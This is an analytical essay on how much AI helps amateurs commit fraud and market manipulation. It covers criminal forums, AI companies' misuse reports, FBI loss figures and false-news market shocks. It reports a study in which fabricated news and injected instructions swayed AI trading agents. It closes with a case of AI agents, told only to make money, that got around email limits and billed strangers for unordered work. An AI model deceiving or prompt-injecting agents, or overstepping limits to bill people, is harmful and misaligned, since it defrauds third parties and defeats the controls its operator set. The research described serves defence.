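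The forums suggest that few people can carry out a whole fraud themselves. On Dread, 72% of the 50,761 accounts posted about only one stage of fraud, such as obtaining card details or forging documents. Only 89 were active in preparation, forgery, bank fraud and laundering. Posts about laundering drew the most replies, which Sundriyal and colleagues attribute to how complicated it is. Posting about a subject doesn't show skill at it, but if experienced criminals specialise this much, help with one stage won't enable a beginner to carry out a whole fraud alone.

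The evidence conflicts partly because different people built the tools. Researchers built both the AI that matched human experts at phishing and the one that won people's trust on WhatsApp. The people complaining on the forums had ordinary chatbots and whatever they could put together themselves. How much AI helps a beginner therefore depends much more on whether somebody sells him the finished product than on what he could get a chatbot to explain.

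### What the newest agents have changed

The experiments are limited evidence about newer models because they used models from 2025 or earlier. Those models could already write a phishing email as effective as an expert's and keep a volunteer's trust for a week. Better agents may well be more persuasive, but earlier models had already given beginners their largest gain, from clumsy messages to convincing ones. Newer models may also contain more useful information, but a beginner still has to get past their refusals, and forum users in 2026 described increasingly elaborate attempts to do so.

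Agents should help most with carrying out the work, since they can act as well as write. The best evidence comes from a second sample in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which runs to 10 July 2026. From January, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers did, mostly to write the ordinary software that any business needs, legal or not. They used agents mainly for dull administrative work and for running fake accounts. Discussion of phone farms (racks of real handsets that make fake accounts look like separate people) also increased noticeably.

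AI has helped beginners get further than before, but it hasn't necessarily made them money. Many still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of the tools without expertise. Others said they had finished software with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Prices for software work on the forums fell as more people became able to do it, and some members were working low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income from fraud.

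Agents have therefore changed the routine part of running a fraud more than the parts that were already scarce. The Cambridge researchers found no market for AI cash-out services in their sample up to the end of 2025, and their account of 2026 doesn't mention one. They would expect guides and tools to spread on the forums if such a service worked, though a group that had one might keep it to itself. Their data also stop in July, and the agents on sale have improved since then.

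## What has happened so far, and how much money has been lost?

AI companies can see crimes more directly than people who read criminals' forum posts, because a scammer who wants ChatGPT to write to a victim has to type in what the message should achieve. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish reports on criminals they have caught and banned. These reports are the most detailed evidence of how criminals use AI, but they usually leave out how much money was lost, because the companies can read a message asking a victim to pay but seldom learn whether the victim paid.

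### People working alone

One of the clearest cases of a non-expert using AI is a person in Britain who sold ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the seller had advertised on Dread and other criminal forums since at least January 2025. The ransomware alone cost $400, a kit with tools for managing victims $800, and a program that hides malware from antivirus scanners $1,200. Anthropic judged the ransomware capable, but the seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix faults in the code without Claude.

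The Cambridge researchers found no significant evidence that beginners who asked for criminal chatbots went on to produce working tools, so this seller looks like an exception. But the seller only had to make the software, while the buyers still had to break into a company, collect the ransom and launder it. Anthropic did not say how many people bought or used the ransomware.

Anthropic inferred the seller's lack of skill from what they asked Claude to do. This is risky because skilled programmers also let AI write their code to save time, so heavy use doesn't prove that someone couldn't manage without it. Anthropic also found a Russian-speaking developer who relied heavily on Claude to write malicious software despite knowing the inner workings of Windows well.

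Another criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The thefts may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude helped choose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic reported that most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, but not whether anyone paid. If all 17 had paid sums in that range, the thief would have collected between $1.3 million and $8.5 million.

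This thief was probably not a beginner. Claude worked from a file of the thief's preferred methods, which a beginner would be unlikely to have. The thief seems to have already known what needed to be done and used AI to do the work of a team.

Some lone attackers aren't after money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French speaker who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The attacker got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions. The attacker then built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people connected with a political movement. One person did all of this in about a month, using AI services billed to customers whose credentials the attacker had stolen. The people whose opinions became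 public were seriously harmed, but figures for financial losses would not include that harm.

None of these people is much like Colin, and someone like him would be harder for an AI company to find. Most of his messages would look like love letters, and forty victims is a small operation compared with the cases companies choose to publish. He might also never open an account with the company. In 2025 Anthropic found someone running a bot on Telegram, a messaging app, that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers. It could ban the bot's operator, but the customers used Anthropic's model only through the bot. The published cases therefore probably underrepresent lone romance scammers, though nobody knows by how much.

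### Organised groups

Some of the best evidence that AI can replace a missing skill comes from people backed by a government. North Korea has sent thousands of people around the world to deceive companies into hiring them as remote IT workers, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints about internet crime. Their wages help pay for the country's weapons programme.

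In the past, these workers were skilled programmers who had trained for years at North Korean universities. Those Anthropic found in 2025 did not seem able to write code, or even a professional email, without Claude. Anthropic published simulated versions of their questions, in which one worker asks how to use Outlook and another asks what a message about "our first picnic of the season" means. The workers still passed technical interviews and did work that satisfied their employers. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with doing a job they already had.

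North Korea could once send out only as many workers as it could train to program, but AI seems to have removed that limit. The FBI estimates, in a figure Anthropic cites, that the scheme earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That total can't be attributed to AI, because the scheme was already running when the workers had to write their own code.

In the dating-app case, AI replaced labour more than skill. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with AI personas, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 real users. Users had a limited number of messages and paid for more with coins they bought in the app, so the studio could earn more the longer they chatted.

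That comes to about 170,000 messages a day. A person sending one every 30 seconds for eight hours would send 960, so the studio would have needed about 175 people to do the same work by hand. The romance-baiting operation that Gressel and colleagues examined had more, with about 260 people chatting to targets. At $2 an hour, the Philippine wage that Heiding mentioned, the studio's 175 workers would have cost about $2,800 a day, which an organised business could have afforded but someone like Colin could not.

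The studio still needed people. Roughly one profile in four belonged to a real person, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. These people did what the AI personas could not, and a user who had seen one real face on a video call had less reason to doubt the other profiles. For their messages, a weaker AI model offered three replies and they tapped one. When no real person was available, the software could show a recording in place of a live video. It also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a machine.

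The studio could also avoid the cash-out problem. Its victims bought coins in what looked like an ordinary app, so it could collect the money through payment processors and had no obvious need for mules. A beginner could not easily copy this, because the studio had to publish more than 20 apps and disguise them well enough to get past Apple's and Google's reviewers. Anthropic did not say how much the users lost.

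Scam operations in Cambodia use AI in a more familiar way, to help a large staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one that targeted Indonesian men with social media advertisements for a dating service called Klub Romantis. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram, where people using ChatGPT took over much of the conversation. A "mentor" persuaded him to complete a series of increasingly expensive tasks. The scammers then invented a final fee and blocked him once he had paid all he could.

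The operation had departments for finding targets, receiving them and supervising the staff. It used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports on how much each victim might still pay. One user gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

A related group in Cambodia targeted people who had already lost money to scams. It posed as law firms that could recover the money for a fee, and sometimes as the FBI's complaint centre. It used ChatGPT mostly for translation, and sometimes asked it for replies that sounded American or lawyerly.

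OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a third network, probably in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet. It ran romance, investment and gambling scams at the same time, and its staff also posed as police officers collecting fines. They used ChatGPT to make forged passports, legal notices and a fake cryptocurrency trading screen. Some users kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations referred to detention and attempts to escape. Some of the people typing the messages may therefore have been trafficked, like many of those Gressel and colleagues interviewed.

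OpenAI's evidence about money comes mainly from the scammers. The Klub Romantis group appeared to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. The Poipet network may have contacted hundreds of people, some of whom reportedly lost thousands of dollars each. OpenAI could not verify these losses, and scam workers have reason to exaggerate to their bosses.

It is also unclear from these cases how much of the money the groups made because of AI. OpenAI thought that targeted advertising was a key reason people responded to Klub Romantis. More generally, it judged that how a scam reaches its targets matters a great deal to its success, whatever the scammers use AI for. A group with an advertising budget, trained staff and a way to collect payments could have run much the same scam with human translators.

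### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic said in 2026 that sophisticated cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its examples were a hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker), some financially motivated criminals and a state spy. Each had attacked many victims in a way that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

These are odd examples of unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic's own evidence links the spy to a known Russian espionage group. The criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data on a large scale, and Anthropic elsewhere calls them "advanced threat actors". The hacktivist is a better example, but could still build and manage a system of AI agents. The ransomware seller and the North Korean workers, both from the previous year's report, are better evidence that AI can substitute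 for skill.

The 2026 cases are stronger evidence for a narrower claim that Anthropic also makes, that AI has cut the cost of familiar kinds of attack but left the amount attackers could make from them much the same. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. AI agents searched for weaknesses, wrote tools and sorted through stolen data, while people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

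Anthropic also warns that its cases are not typical, since it picked the most notable and novel ones. They can show what is possible, but not how often it happens. They also leave out everyone who ran an open-weight model privately. Anthropic has some interest in readers believing that its models are powerful, because it sells them.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, announced "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency draws on reports from the organisations under attack. Attackers were combining widely available hacking software, originally made for testing defences, with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. AI was making their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. However, they exploited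 no new weaknesses, and the agency thought the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability.

The rise seems to have been recent. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, at the start of that month, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in software flaws that AI was helping to uncover. The agency took a similar view of what AI changes in its annual review. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers quicker and more efficient but probably not to change what they want.

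The NCSC and Anthropic therefore agree more than Anthropic's boldest sentence suggests. Both think attackers are mostly doing what they did before, faster and at a lower cost. But the NCSC was comparing AI with what the typical attacker could already do, and a beginner can do much less. Even if AI gives an experienced hacker no new abilities, it may greatly help someone who has never written a program, as it apparently did for the ransomware seller.

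### The FBI's figures

The companies' cases can't be added up, because they contain demands and boasts more often than confirmed payments. Victims' complaints are a better source. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It classed 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). The average loss was about $40,000 in an AI-related complaint and $21,000 across all complaints.

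The average loss is about twice as high in complaints that mention AI, mainly because more of them are about investment fraud, in which victims lose far more than in most other crimes. Investment fraud accounts for 19% of AI-related complaints and 7% of all complaints. Without it, the average losses are similar, at about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

The FBI data allow the same comparison for particular crimes:

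| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of this type | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $145,000 | $118,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Technical support scams | 574 | 1.2% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and confidence scams | 626 | 2.7% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
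| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $1,700 | $1,400 |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to divert a company's payment. The average loss was much higher when the complaint mentioned AI, but there were only 135 such complaints, so a few very large thefts could explain the difference. In romance scams, which are closest to Colin's, victims who mentioned AI lost less on average than those who didn't.

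These averages don't fit easily with INTERPOL's finding that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, but both could be true, because a scammer can also make more profit by finding more victims or spending less on each one.

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million, or 71%. Scams in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble account for little more than $5 million, although voice cloning gets much more attention than investment fraud. People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and lost $352 million, or 39% of the total. They suffered 37% of the losses from all internet crime, so AI-related fraud does not seem to affect older people much more heavily than other fraud does.

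The types that the FBI lists for AI-related complaints add up to 13,496, which leaves out about 40% of the complaints but only about 11% of the losses.

### Why the count may be too low

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article in the security trade press, calls the $893 million a minimum. The main reason to agree is that most victims can't tell whether a scammer used AI. If AI-written emails work as well as an expert's, as they did in the trial by Heiding, Lermen and their colleagues, victims have no good way to tell which kind they received. Only 803 of the 191,561 complaints about phishing and similar messages mention AI, or about one in 240, but the share that involved AI is almost certainly much higher.

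Losses from romance baiting are another check on the FBI's figure for AI-related losses. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and the FBI attributes these scams largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use trafficked workers. All the scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT at work, though they were not a random sample. If AI played some part in all these scams, it was involved in losses eight times the FBI's AI-related figure.

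Many victims also never complain, sometimes because they don't know they are victims. In 2025 FBI agents contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% didn't know it was a scam. The agents were looking for scams still in progress, so that figure is probably higher than it would be for victims in general. Companies that paid a North Korean worker and received acceptable work may not report a loss either.

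The FBI's count is also mostly American. People in more than 200 other countries filed complaints, but they account for less than $1.6 billion of the $20.9 billion lost. Only 4,106 complaints came from the United Kingdom. Indonesia is not among the 20 foreign countries with the most complaints, so at most 918 complaints about internet crime of any kind came from there in the whole year. OpenAI thought that the Klub Romantis group alone was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, and hardly any of them can have told the FBI.

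A second American count doesn't fill these gaps. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, put losses from investment scams at $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. That is fairly close to the FBI's figure of $8.6 billion, but adding the two could count some losses twice, since a victim can complain to both agencies. The trade commission's figure also doesn't show how much of the loss involved AI.

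### Why the count may mislead

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI. That would include a complaint from a man who lost his savings to a fake fund that claimed to trade with AI, even if the scammer wrote every word himself. It would also include one from a woman who wrongly suspected that a skilled impressionist had used a cloned voice. Nobody knows how common such complaints are, so the losses in which scammers used AI could be lower than $893 million.

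The FBI also reads too much into its own figures. It reports that investment scams caused more than $8 billion in losses, of which only $632 million came from complaints mentioning AI. It says this gap shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap would look the same if most of the scammers had not used AI.

Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not measure the harm AI caused. Suppose a scam compound took $10 million a year before ChatGPT existed, and takes $12 million now that its staff use it in every conversation. AI is involved in all $12 million of the losses but has caused only $2 million of them. If one victim in 30 mentions AI, and those victims lose as much as the others, the FBI counts $400,000 in AI-related losses. That is far less than the losses involving AI, and also less than the losses AI caused. But if the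 compound would have taken $12 million without AI, then AI caused none of the losses, and $400,000 overstates its harm.

To find out how much AI has added to losses, someone would have to estimate what scammers would have stolen without it. The overall trend is not much help. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and to $20.9 billion in 2025. They grew by about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022 and 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, but the average yearly increase in dollars rose slightly, from about $3.1 billion to $3.5 billion.

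Losses did not start to grow noticeably faster, as they should have if AI had set off a sudden wave of new fraud. AI may still have added billions to the losses. The pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom may have pushed up the earlier figures, so growth might have slowed much more without AI. The totals also depend on how many victims report fraud and how well banks stop payments, both of which can change from year to year.

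The FBI first published AI-related figures for 2025, as KTVU noted, so there is no trend yet. The 2026 figures should allow a first comparison, but even a large increase would be hard to interpret. As people hear more about cloned voices and fake profiles, more victims will suspect AI and mention it, so the count could double without any change in what scammers do.

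## Can one person with AI move a market?

The victims of market manipulation buy or sell on an exchange, and the profit arrives in the manipulator's own brokerage account. Unlike a romance scammer, the manipulator doesn't have to persuade each victim to send money. Colin wouldn't need a money mule, and one believable lie might replace two months of messages to Ruth.

A single false post can move even the largest markets for a few minutes, and one did so years before AI could write convincing news. Profiting from it is harder, because the manipulator has to hold the asset or a bet against it beforehand, get enough people to believe the lie, and close the position before the price returns to normal. AI helps a lot with creating the lie, sometimes with getting people to believe it, and hardly at all with the trading.

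### False news

In April 2013 a group called the Syrian Electronic Army hijacked the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, lost $136.5 billion of its value in three minutes, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that the AP and the White House denied the report and that prices recovered about as quickly as they had fallen. The group didn't need AI, because anyone could have written the post. It worked because it came from a trusted account with nearly two million followers.

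In May 2023 a picture of smoke rising beside what was supposed to be the Pentagon spread on Twitter. It actually showed part of a rectangular building. AI tools had apparently generated it, according to Michigan Public (2023), an American radio network. Punching Up (2023), a University of Sheffield journalism site, reported that the S&P 500 went from 0.02% up on the day to 0.15% down in three minutes. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reported a fall of 0.29% from the previous Friday's close and said the dip lasted ten minutes. Prices had therefore probably recovered before the local fire department posted a denial, which the fact-checkers at PolitiFact timed at just before 10:30.

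The largest swing seems to have come from a mistake. On 7 April 2025, when investors were anxious about President Trump's new tariffs, an X account with about 700 followers posted that he was considering a 90-day pause. Two minutes later an account with 850,000 followers repeated the claim, according to PolitiFact. Michigan Public (2025) reported that analysts on the television channel CNBC discussed it, and the Reuters news agency then published a headline citing CNBC. The S&P 500 rose more than 7%, then lost nearly all of the gain when the White House denied the story, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) traced the headline to one person's apparent misreading of an interview with a White House adviser.

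| Date | False report | Role of AI | Move in the S&P 500 | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Explosions at the White House | None | Down about 0.8% | A few minutes |
| May 2023 | Explosion near the Pentagon | Apparently generated the picture | Down 0.29% from the previous close | About 10 minutes |
| April 2025 | Pause in American tariffs | No known role | Up more than 7%, then back | About 30 minutes |

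The false report may not have caused all of the 2025 swing. Michigan Public reports a swing of $2.4 trillion in the ten minutes from 10:08, but PolitiFact dates the first post to 10:11. Either prices had already begun to move for another reason, or one of the times is slightly wrong.

The only shock known to involve AI was the smallest. Three famous cases are limited evidence, since false posts that don't move markets rarely make the news, and today's AI would produce a better picture. But a better picture still wouldn't have had the AP's reputation behind it. In 2025 the account with 700 followers moved the market only because much larger accounts repeated its claim, on a morning when investors badly wanted good news. AI lets a person forge a photograph without learning how, and it may help them break into a trusted account, but it can't give them a trusted name or make investors anxious.

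### Why a huge swing can earn very little

The billions of dollars are a poor guide to what a manipulator could take. Suppose Colin has $10,000 and knows that one of these false reports is about to appear. He bets all of it on the S&P 500, correctly predicting which way it will move, and gets out at the best possible moment. Before costs, he makes about $80 from the White House report, $30 from the Pentagon picture and $700 from the tariff headline.

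He could make more by borrowing. If he controlled $200,000 of shares with his $10,000, he would earn about $1,600 from the White House report. But a 5% move in the wrong direction would then lose him the whole $10,000, and on the morning of the tariff headline prices moved further than that within minutes. He would also have to time the trade almost perfectly, because each of these false reports stopped affecting prices within about half an hour.

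Someone who just wants to cause disruption, as a political hacker might, needs only the post. Someone who wants money will usually do better with an asset that few people trade, because a much smaller audience can push its price much further.

### Pump and dump

Suppose Colin spends his $10,000 on 100,000 shares in a tiny company, at 10 cents each. He promotes the company until the price reaches 20 cents and his shares are worth $20,000 on paper. To collect that money, he needs other people to buy his shares at that price. Forty people with $500 each would be enough, if they all bought when he wanted to sell. If only ten did, he would sell a quarter of his shares for $5,000 and might struggle to sell the rest at any price.

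AI could help Colin more with this than with any other form of manipulation. He needs only a few dozen people who trust him, not the AP's two million followers, and AI lets him talk cheaply to thousands to find them. It could also fill a chat group with invented investors who agree with him. Forum members whom the Cambridge researchers studied were already using AI agents to run fake accounts, and the Chinese dating-app studio had thousands of AI personas.

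Colin still needs the $10,000, and his broker has a record of when he bought and sold. He might be able to open an account in another name with a forged identity, but he would then have the usual difficulty getting his money out.

### A fake takeover bid

One amateur tried to reach an audience by getting the company itself to announce the false news. In 2024 Christopher Woolcott, a Londoner with debts, bought almost £70,000 of shares in Touchstone Exploration, a Canadian oil and gas company listed on London's market for smaller companies. He then invented a private equity firm and offered £154 million for Touchstone, about twice its market value. If the company had announced the bid, he could have made around £70,000.

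Woolcott told investigators he had used ChatGPT for document templates and guidance, according to Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026). He forged letters from a bank and a solicitor, using logos downloaded from Google and made-up signatures. Touchstone's chief executive thought a cash offer at almost double the share price was "too good to be true". Woolcott then met him at a London hotel, using a false name and a Boston accent, and pressed for a public announcement. He had also joined an online group of Touchstone investors and planned to leak the news to them.

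The plan failed. Investigators at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator, traced him through trading records, phone records and security cameras. They found that three phone numbers belonging to his invented characters all led to one handset. He pleaded guilty to fraud and forgery, and in November 2026 a court gave him a suspended two-year sentence, according to the FCA's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026).

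Woolcott was close to a non-expert in the sense used here. Law360's *Amateur Trader Spared Prison Over Fake Oil Biz Takeover Bid* calls him an amateur trader, and his forgeries were crude. But ChatGPT probably added little to what he could do, because he could also have found templates for business letters with a search engine. It may have saved him time or encouraged him to try. He still had to put up £70,000, buy the shares in his own, his wife's and his son's names, and face a chief executive who already doubted him. A newer model could have improved the letters without changing any of that.

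### Crypto tokens and prediction markets

Crypto tokens remove some of the barriers that Woolcott faced. Anyone can create a token and keep much of the supply, often without giving their name, and there may be no chief executive to convince.

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) studied tokens linked to projects that claimed to trade with AI. The 925,323 holders had a combined net loss of $191.7 million. The top 1% of wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains, which implies total gains of about $2.2 billion and total losses of about $2.4 billion. On average, the tokens fell 93% from their peaks.

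Yu and his colleagues say this pattern resembles a pump and dump, but they attribute the high prices to excitement about AI rather than organised promotion. Their figures show how much money can pass from late buyers to early ones when almost anybody can issue an asset, but not that anyone broke the law or that AI wrote any of the promotion.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcome of future events, may also be vulnerable when a contract has few traders, because a false report might then need to fool only a handful of them. Whoever spread the report would still need to buy contracts beforehand and sell them before anyone checked it.

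### Spoofing

A spoofer deceives other traders with orders rather than words, so AI's skill at conversation doesn't help. The spoofer needs enough money or credit to place orders that other traders will notice, and a connection fast enough to cancel those orders before anyone accepts them.

An AI coding agent could write the trading program, which would remove a real barrier for someone like Colin. But he would be competing with professional firms that have faster connections and far more capital. His broker would also receive every order and cancellation under his account, whereas a person who posts a rumour can try to stay anonymous. Of the three forms of manipulation, spoofing is probably the one where AI helps beginners least. Trading programs might also learn to spoof without anyone asking them to, which raises a different question about who is to blame.

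### Why there are few court cases

There seem to be few public cases of someone using AI to manipulate a price, as Woolcott tried to. Some recent American cases involve AI only as bait for investors. In September 2026 the SEC brought cases over fake AI stock-trading schemes in which hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026). *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes an SEC lawsuit that may account for much of that sum. The SEC alleges that the defendants posed as advisers from well-known financial firms in WhatsApp groups and took $12.5 million from more than 300 people through a fake trading platform.

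This was ordinary investment fraud rather than market manipulation, because a fake platform has no market price to manipulate. Complaints about such schemes may also inflate the FBI's count of AI-related fraud, since they mention AI.

The shortage of AI manipulation cases is weak evidence that the crime is rare. Prosecutors have to prove that somebody lied and traded on the lie, but not which software wrote it. In June 2026, for example, American prosecutors went to court to recover more than $19.5 million in cash and shares from pump and dump schemes based in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces Recovery Of $19.5 Million For Victims* (2026). Their claim to the money doesn't depend on whether the promoters used a chatbot. Woolcott's use of ChatGPT became known because he admitted it.

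Cases also take a long time. Woolcott bought his shares in 2024 and was sentenced two years later, so people manipulating prices with AI agents in 2026 may not reach court until 2028. Those who pick very small assets may never get caught. Or there may be few cases because AI hasn't yet given people like Colin the money, accounts and buyers they lack.

### Lying to AI traders

A lie about a company may soon affect trading without any person reading it. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that Robinhood, a broker popular with small investors, began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts in 2026, and that two other brokers, Interactive Brokers and Public, followed. An agent can read far more posts than a person can, so it might act on one from an account with no followers, which no human trader would ever see.

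Wang and Saxena tested whether false posts could change what such agents do. They built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model. Each time, they gave it market data and news about one of 15 American companies, and it decided whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. They then added a piece of text and checked whether the decision changed. They collected about 10,000 decisions across all their experiments.

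In the main test, fabricated news changed 62% of the agent's decisions, while planted text containing new instructions changed only 14%. When the researchers repeated the decisions 150 times without adding anything, none of them changed, so the effect wasn't just random variation.

The gap between 62% and 14% makes sense because the agent's job was to trade on news. An instruction to abandon its strategy conflicted with that job, while a false report looked like the information it was supposed to use. Much of the existing work on protecting AI agents deals with planted instructions, so an agent could pass tests for those and still be easily misled by a false report.

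The agent's decisions depended heavily on whether a report looked credible. Two short reports changed its decision on all 15 companies every time. When the researchers removed the features that made one of them look like real breaking news, such as its apparent source, it no longer changed the agent's decision, although the central claim was the same. They ran each version only five times, on a single company, so the effect may be weaker than this suggests. The type of claim also mattered. In a separate test, vague claims about investors' mood changed 26% of decisions, while legal and regulatory news changed 67%.

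Using a more capable model reduced the effect of false text, but the effect was still large. The researchers tested five of the most effective pieces of false text on three OpenAI models. These texts changed 65% of decisions by GPT-4o-mini, 44% by the larger GPT-4o and 45% by GPT-5, which reasons before it answers. All three models are now old, and the newest ones might be misled less often.

Wang and Saxena also divided the work among several agents, in three different arrangements, and ran another test on eight of the companies:

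| Arrangement | Decisions that false text changed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| Three analysts debate, then a trader decides | 74% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to a trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report separately, another agent combines their reports, then a trader decides | 9% |

Adding agents therefore didn't protect the trader by itself. In the debate, the analysts repeated the false story to one another until it looked like a consensus. In the most successful arrangement, the agent that combined the reports compared the story with the other evidence and passed on a more cautious summary, so the trader usually didn't act on the story. But these extra steps take time, and an investor who wants to trade on real news first may not accept the delay.

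### From decisions to prices

Wang and Saxena measured agents' decisions, not changes in real prices. They used past market data and a simulated account, posted nothing in public and placed no real orders, so their 62% is not the chance that a false post would move a share price.

It may also differ from the chance that a post would fool a real agent. The simulated agent couldn't look anything up, and the researchers didn't test what happens when genuine reports contradict the false one, as happened when the White House denied the tariff story within minutes. AutoRedTrader, an attack system by Liu and colleagues that Wang and Saxena cite, succeeded only 27% of the time on Bitcoin data. But the main test was harder for the attacker than real life in one respect, because a label marked the false text as adversarial, and the agent often acted on it anyway. Without the label, false news changed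 between 46% and 72% of decisions by four cheap models from three companies, though the researchers had picked news that worked well on the first of them.

Even if a post fooled one agent, the effect on the price would usually be tiny. In a simulation of two months' trading, false good news led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power. The danger comes from many agents doing this together. A thousand of them would place $16 million of orders. That would barely move Apple's shares, but it would equal nearly a sixth of Touchstone's value, which was about $100 million when Woolcott made his bid.

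People tend to disagree about a rumour. Some buy, some sell and many wait, which limits how far the price moves. Wang and Saxena argue that AI agents could remove this protection, because thousands of them may read the same news and run on the same few models. If they all tried to sell within a few seconds, there might be nobody to buy, and the price could collapse before anyone checked the story or the exchange halted trading.

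This argument is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. They don't simulate a crowd of agents trading with one another, and Wang and Saxena don't estimate how many agents it would take to cause a crash. Their results also suggest that agents would not all react alike. False news changed anywhere from 34% of decisions for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. In a smaller test, the figure fell from 70% to 28% when the researchers switched the agent from aggressive to conservative trading. Real customers will choose different stocks, settings and news sources.

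It also matters whether a person has to approve each trade. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of AI agents that handle money, lists market manipulation among five main areas of threat. It distinguishes between agents that only give advice, agents that trade within limits, and agents that manage a whole portfolio alone. A customer who has to confirm a trade has a chance to doubt the news behind it. Interactive Brokers advertises its service as "controlled by the client", but a client who approves every trade without reading it would provide little protection.

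Many products sold as AI traders may not trade on their own. Of ten crypto projects that Yu and colleagues examined, only three actively traded pooled money, and the researchers couldn't confirm that those three did so without human help. The number of agents that could rush to buy or sell together may therefore be much smaller than the advertising suggests, but it could grow quickly now that ordinary brokers accept AI agents.

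Only someone who had prepared for a stampede would profit from it. Wang and Saxena roughly estimate that a person who traded ahead of the agents in a share that few people trade could make about $10 for each agent fooled. At that rate, a thousand agents would bring in $10,000. Colin would need enough capital to buy first and a brokerage account, which would leave the same kind of trading records that helped the FCA find Woolcott.

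## Is it misuse when a user asks only for profit and the AI cheats?

So far, Colin himself has always decided to cheat. Suppose instead that he gives an AI agent $300 and a way to take payments, and tells it to make as much money as it can. He vaguely imagines that it will run an honest business. Three days later he finds that the agent has been billing strangers for work they never ordered.

This isn't misuse in the sense used here, because Colin didn't deliberately use the system to cause harm. Whether it is misalignment is less clear. The agent pursued the aim faithfully if it was only to "make money", but went against it if the aim included everything Colin would have added had he thought of it, such as not billing strangers.

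### Bills for work that nobody ordered

Something very like this happened in the summer of 2026. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave each of seven leading models $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours, and told them to "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked public software projects for problems and emailed free reports to their owners. When it hit its email limits, it sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each, through the payment company Stripe, because Stripe would deliver them itself. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive, then decided it was legitimate because the recipients had already received a free report. Grok 4.5 got around its own email limit in the same way, though it billed strangers only $81.

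The two models' invoices came to $12,431. Nobody paid, and Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

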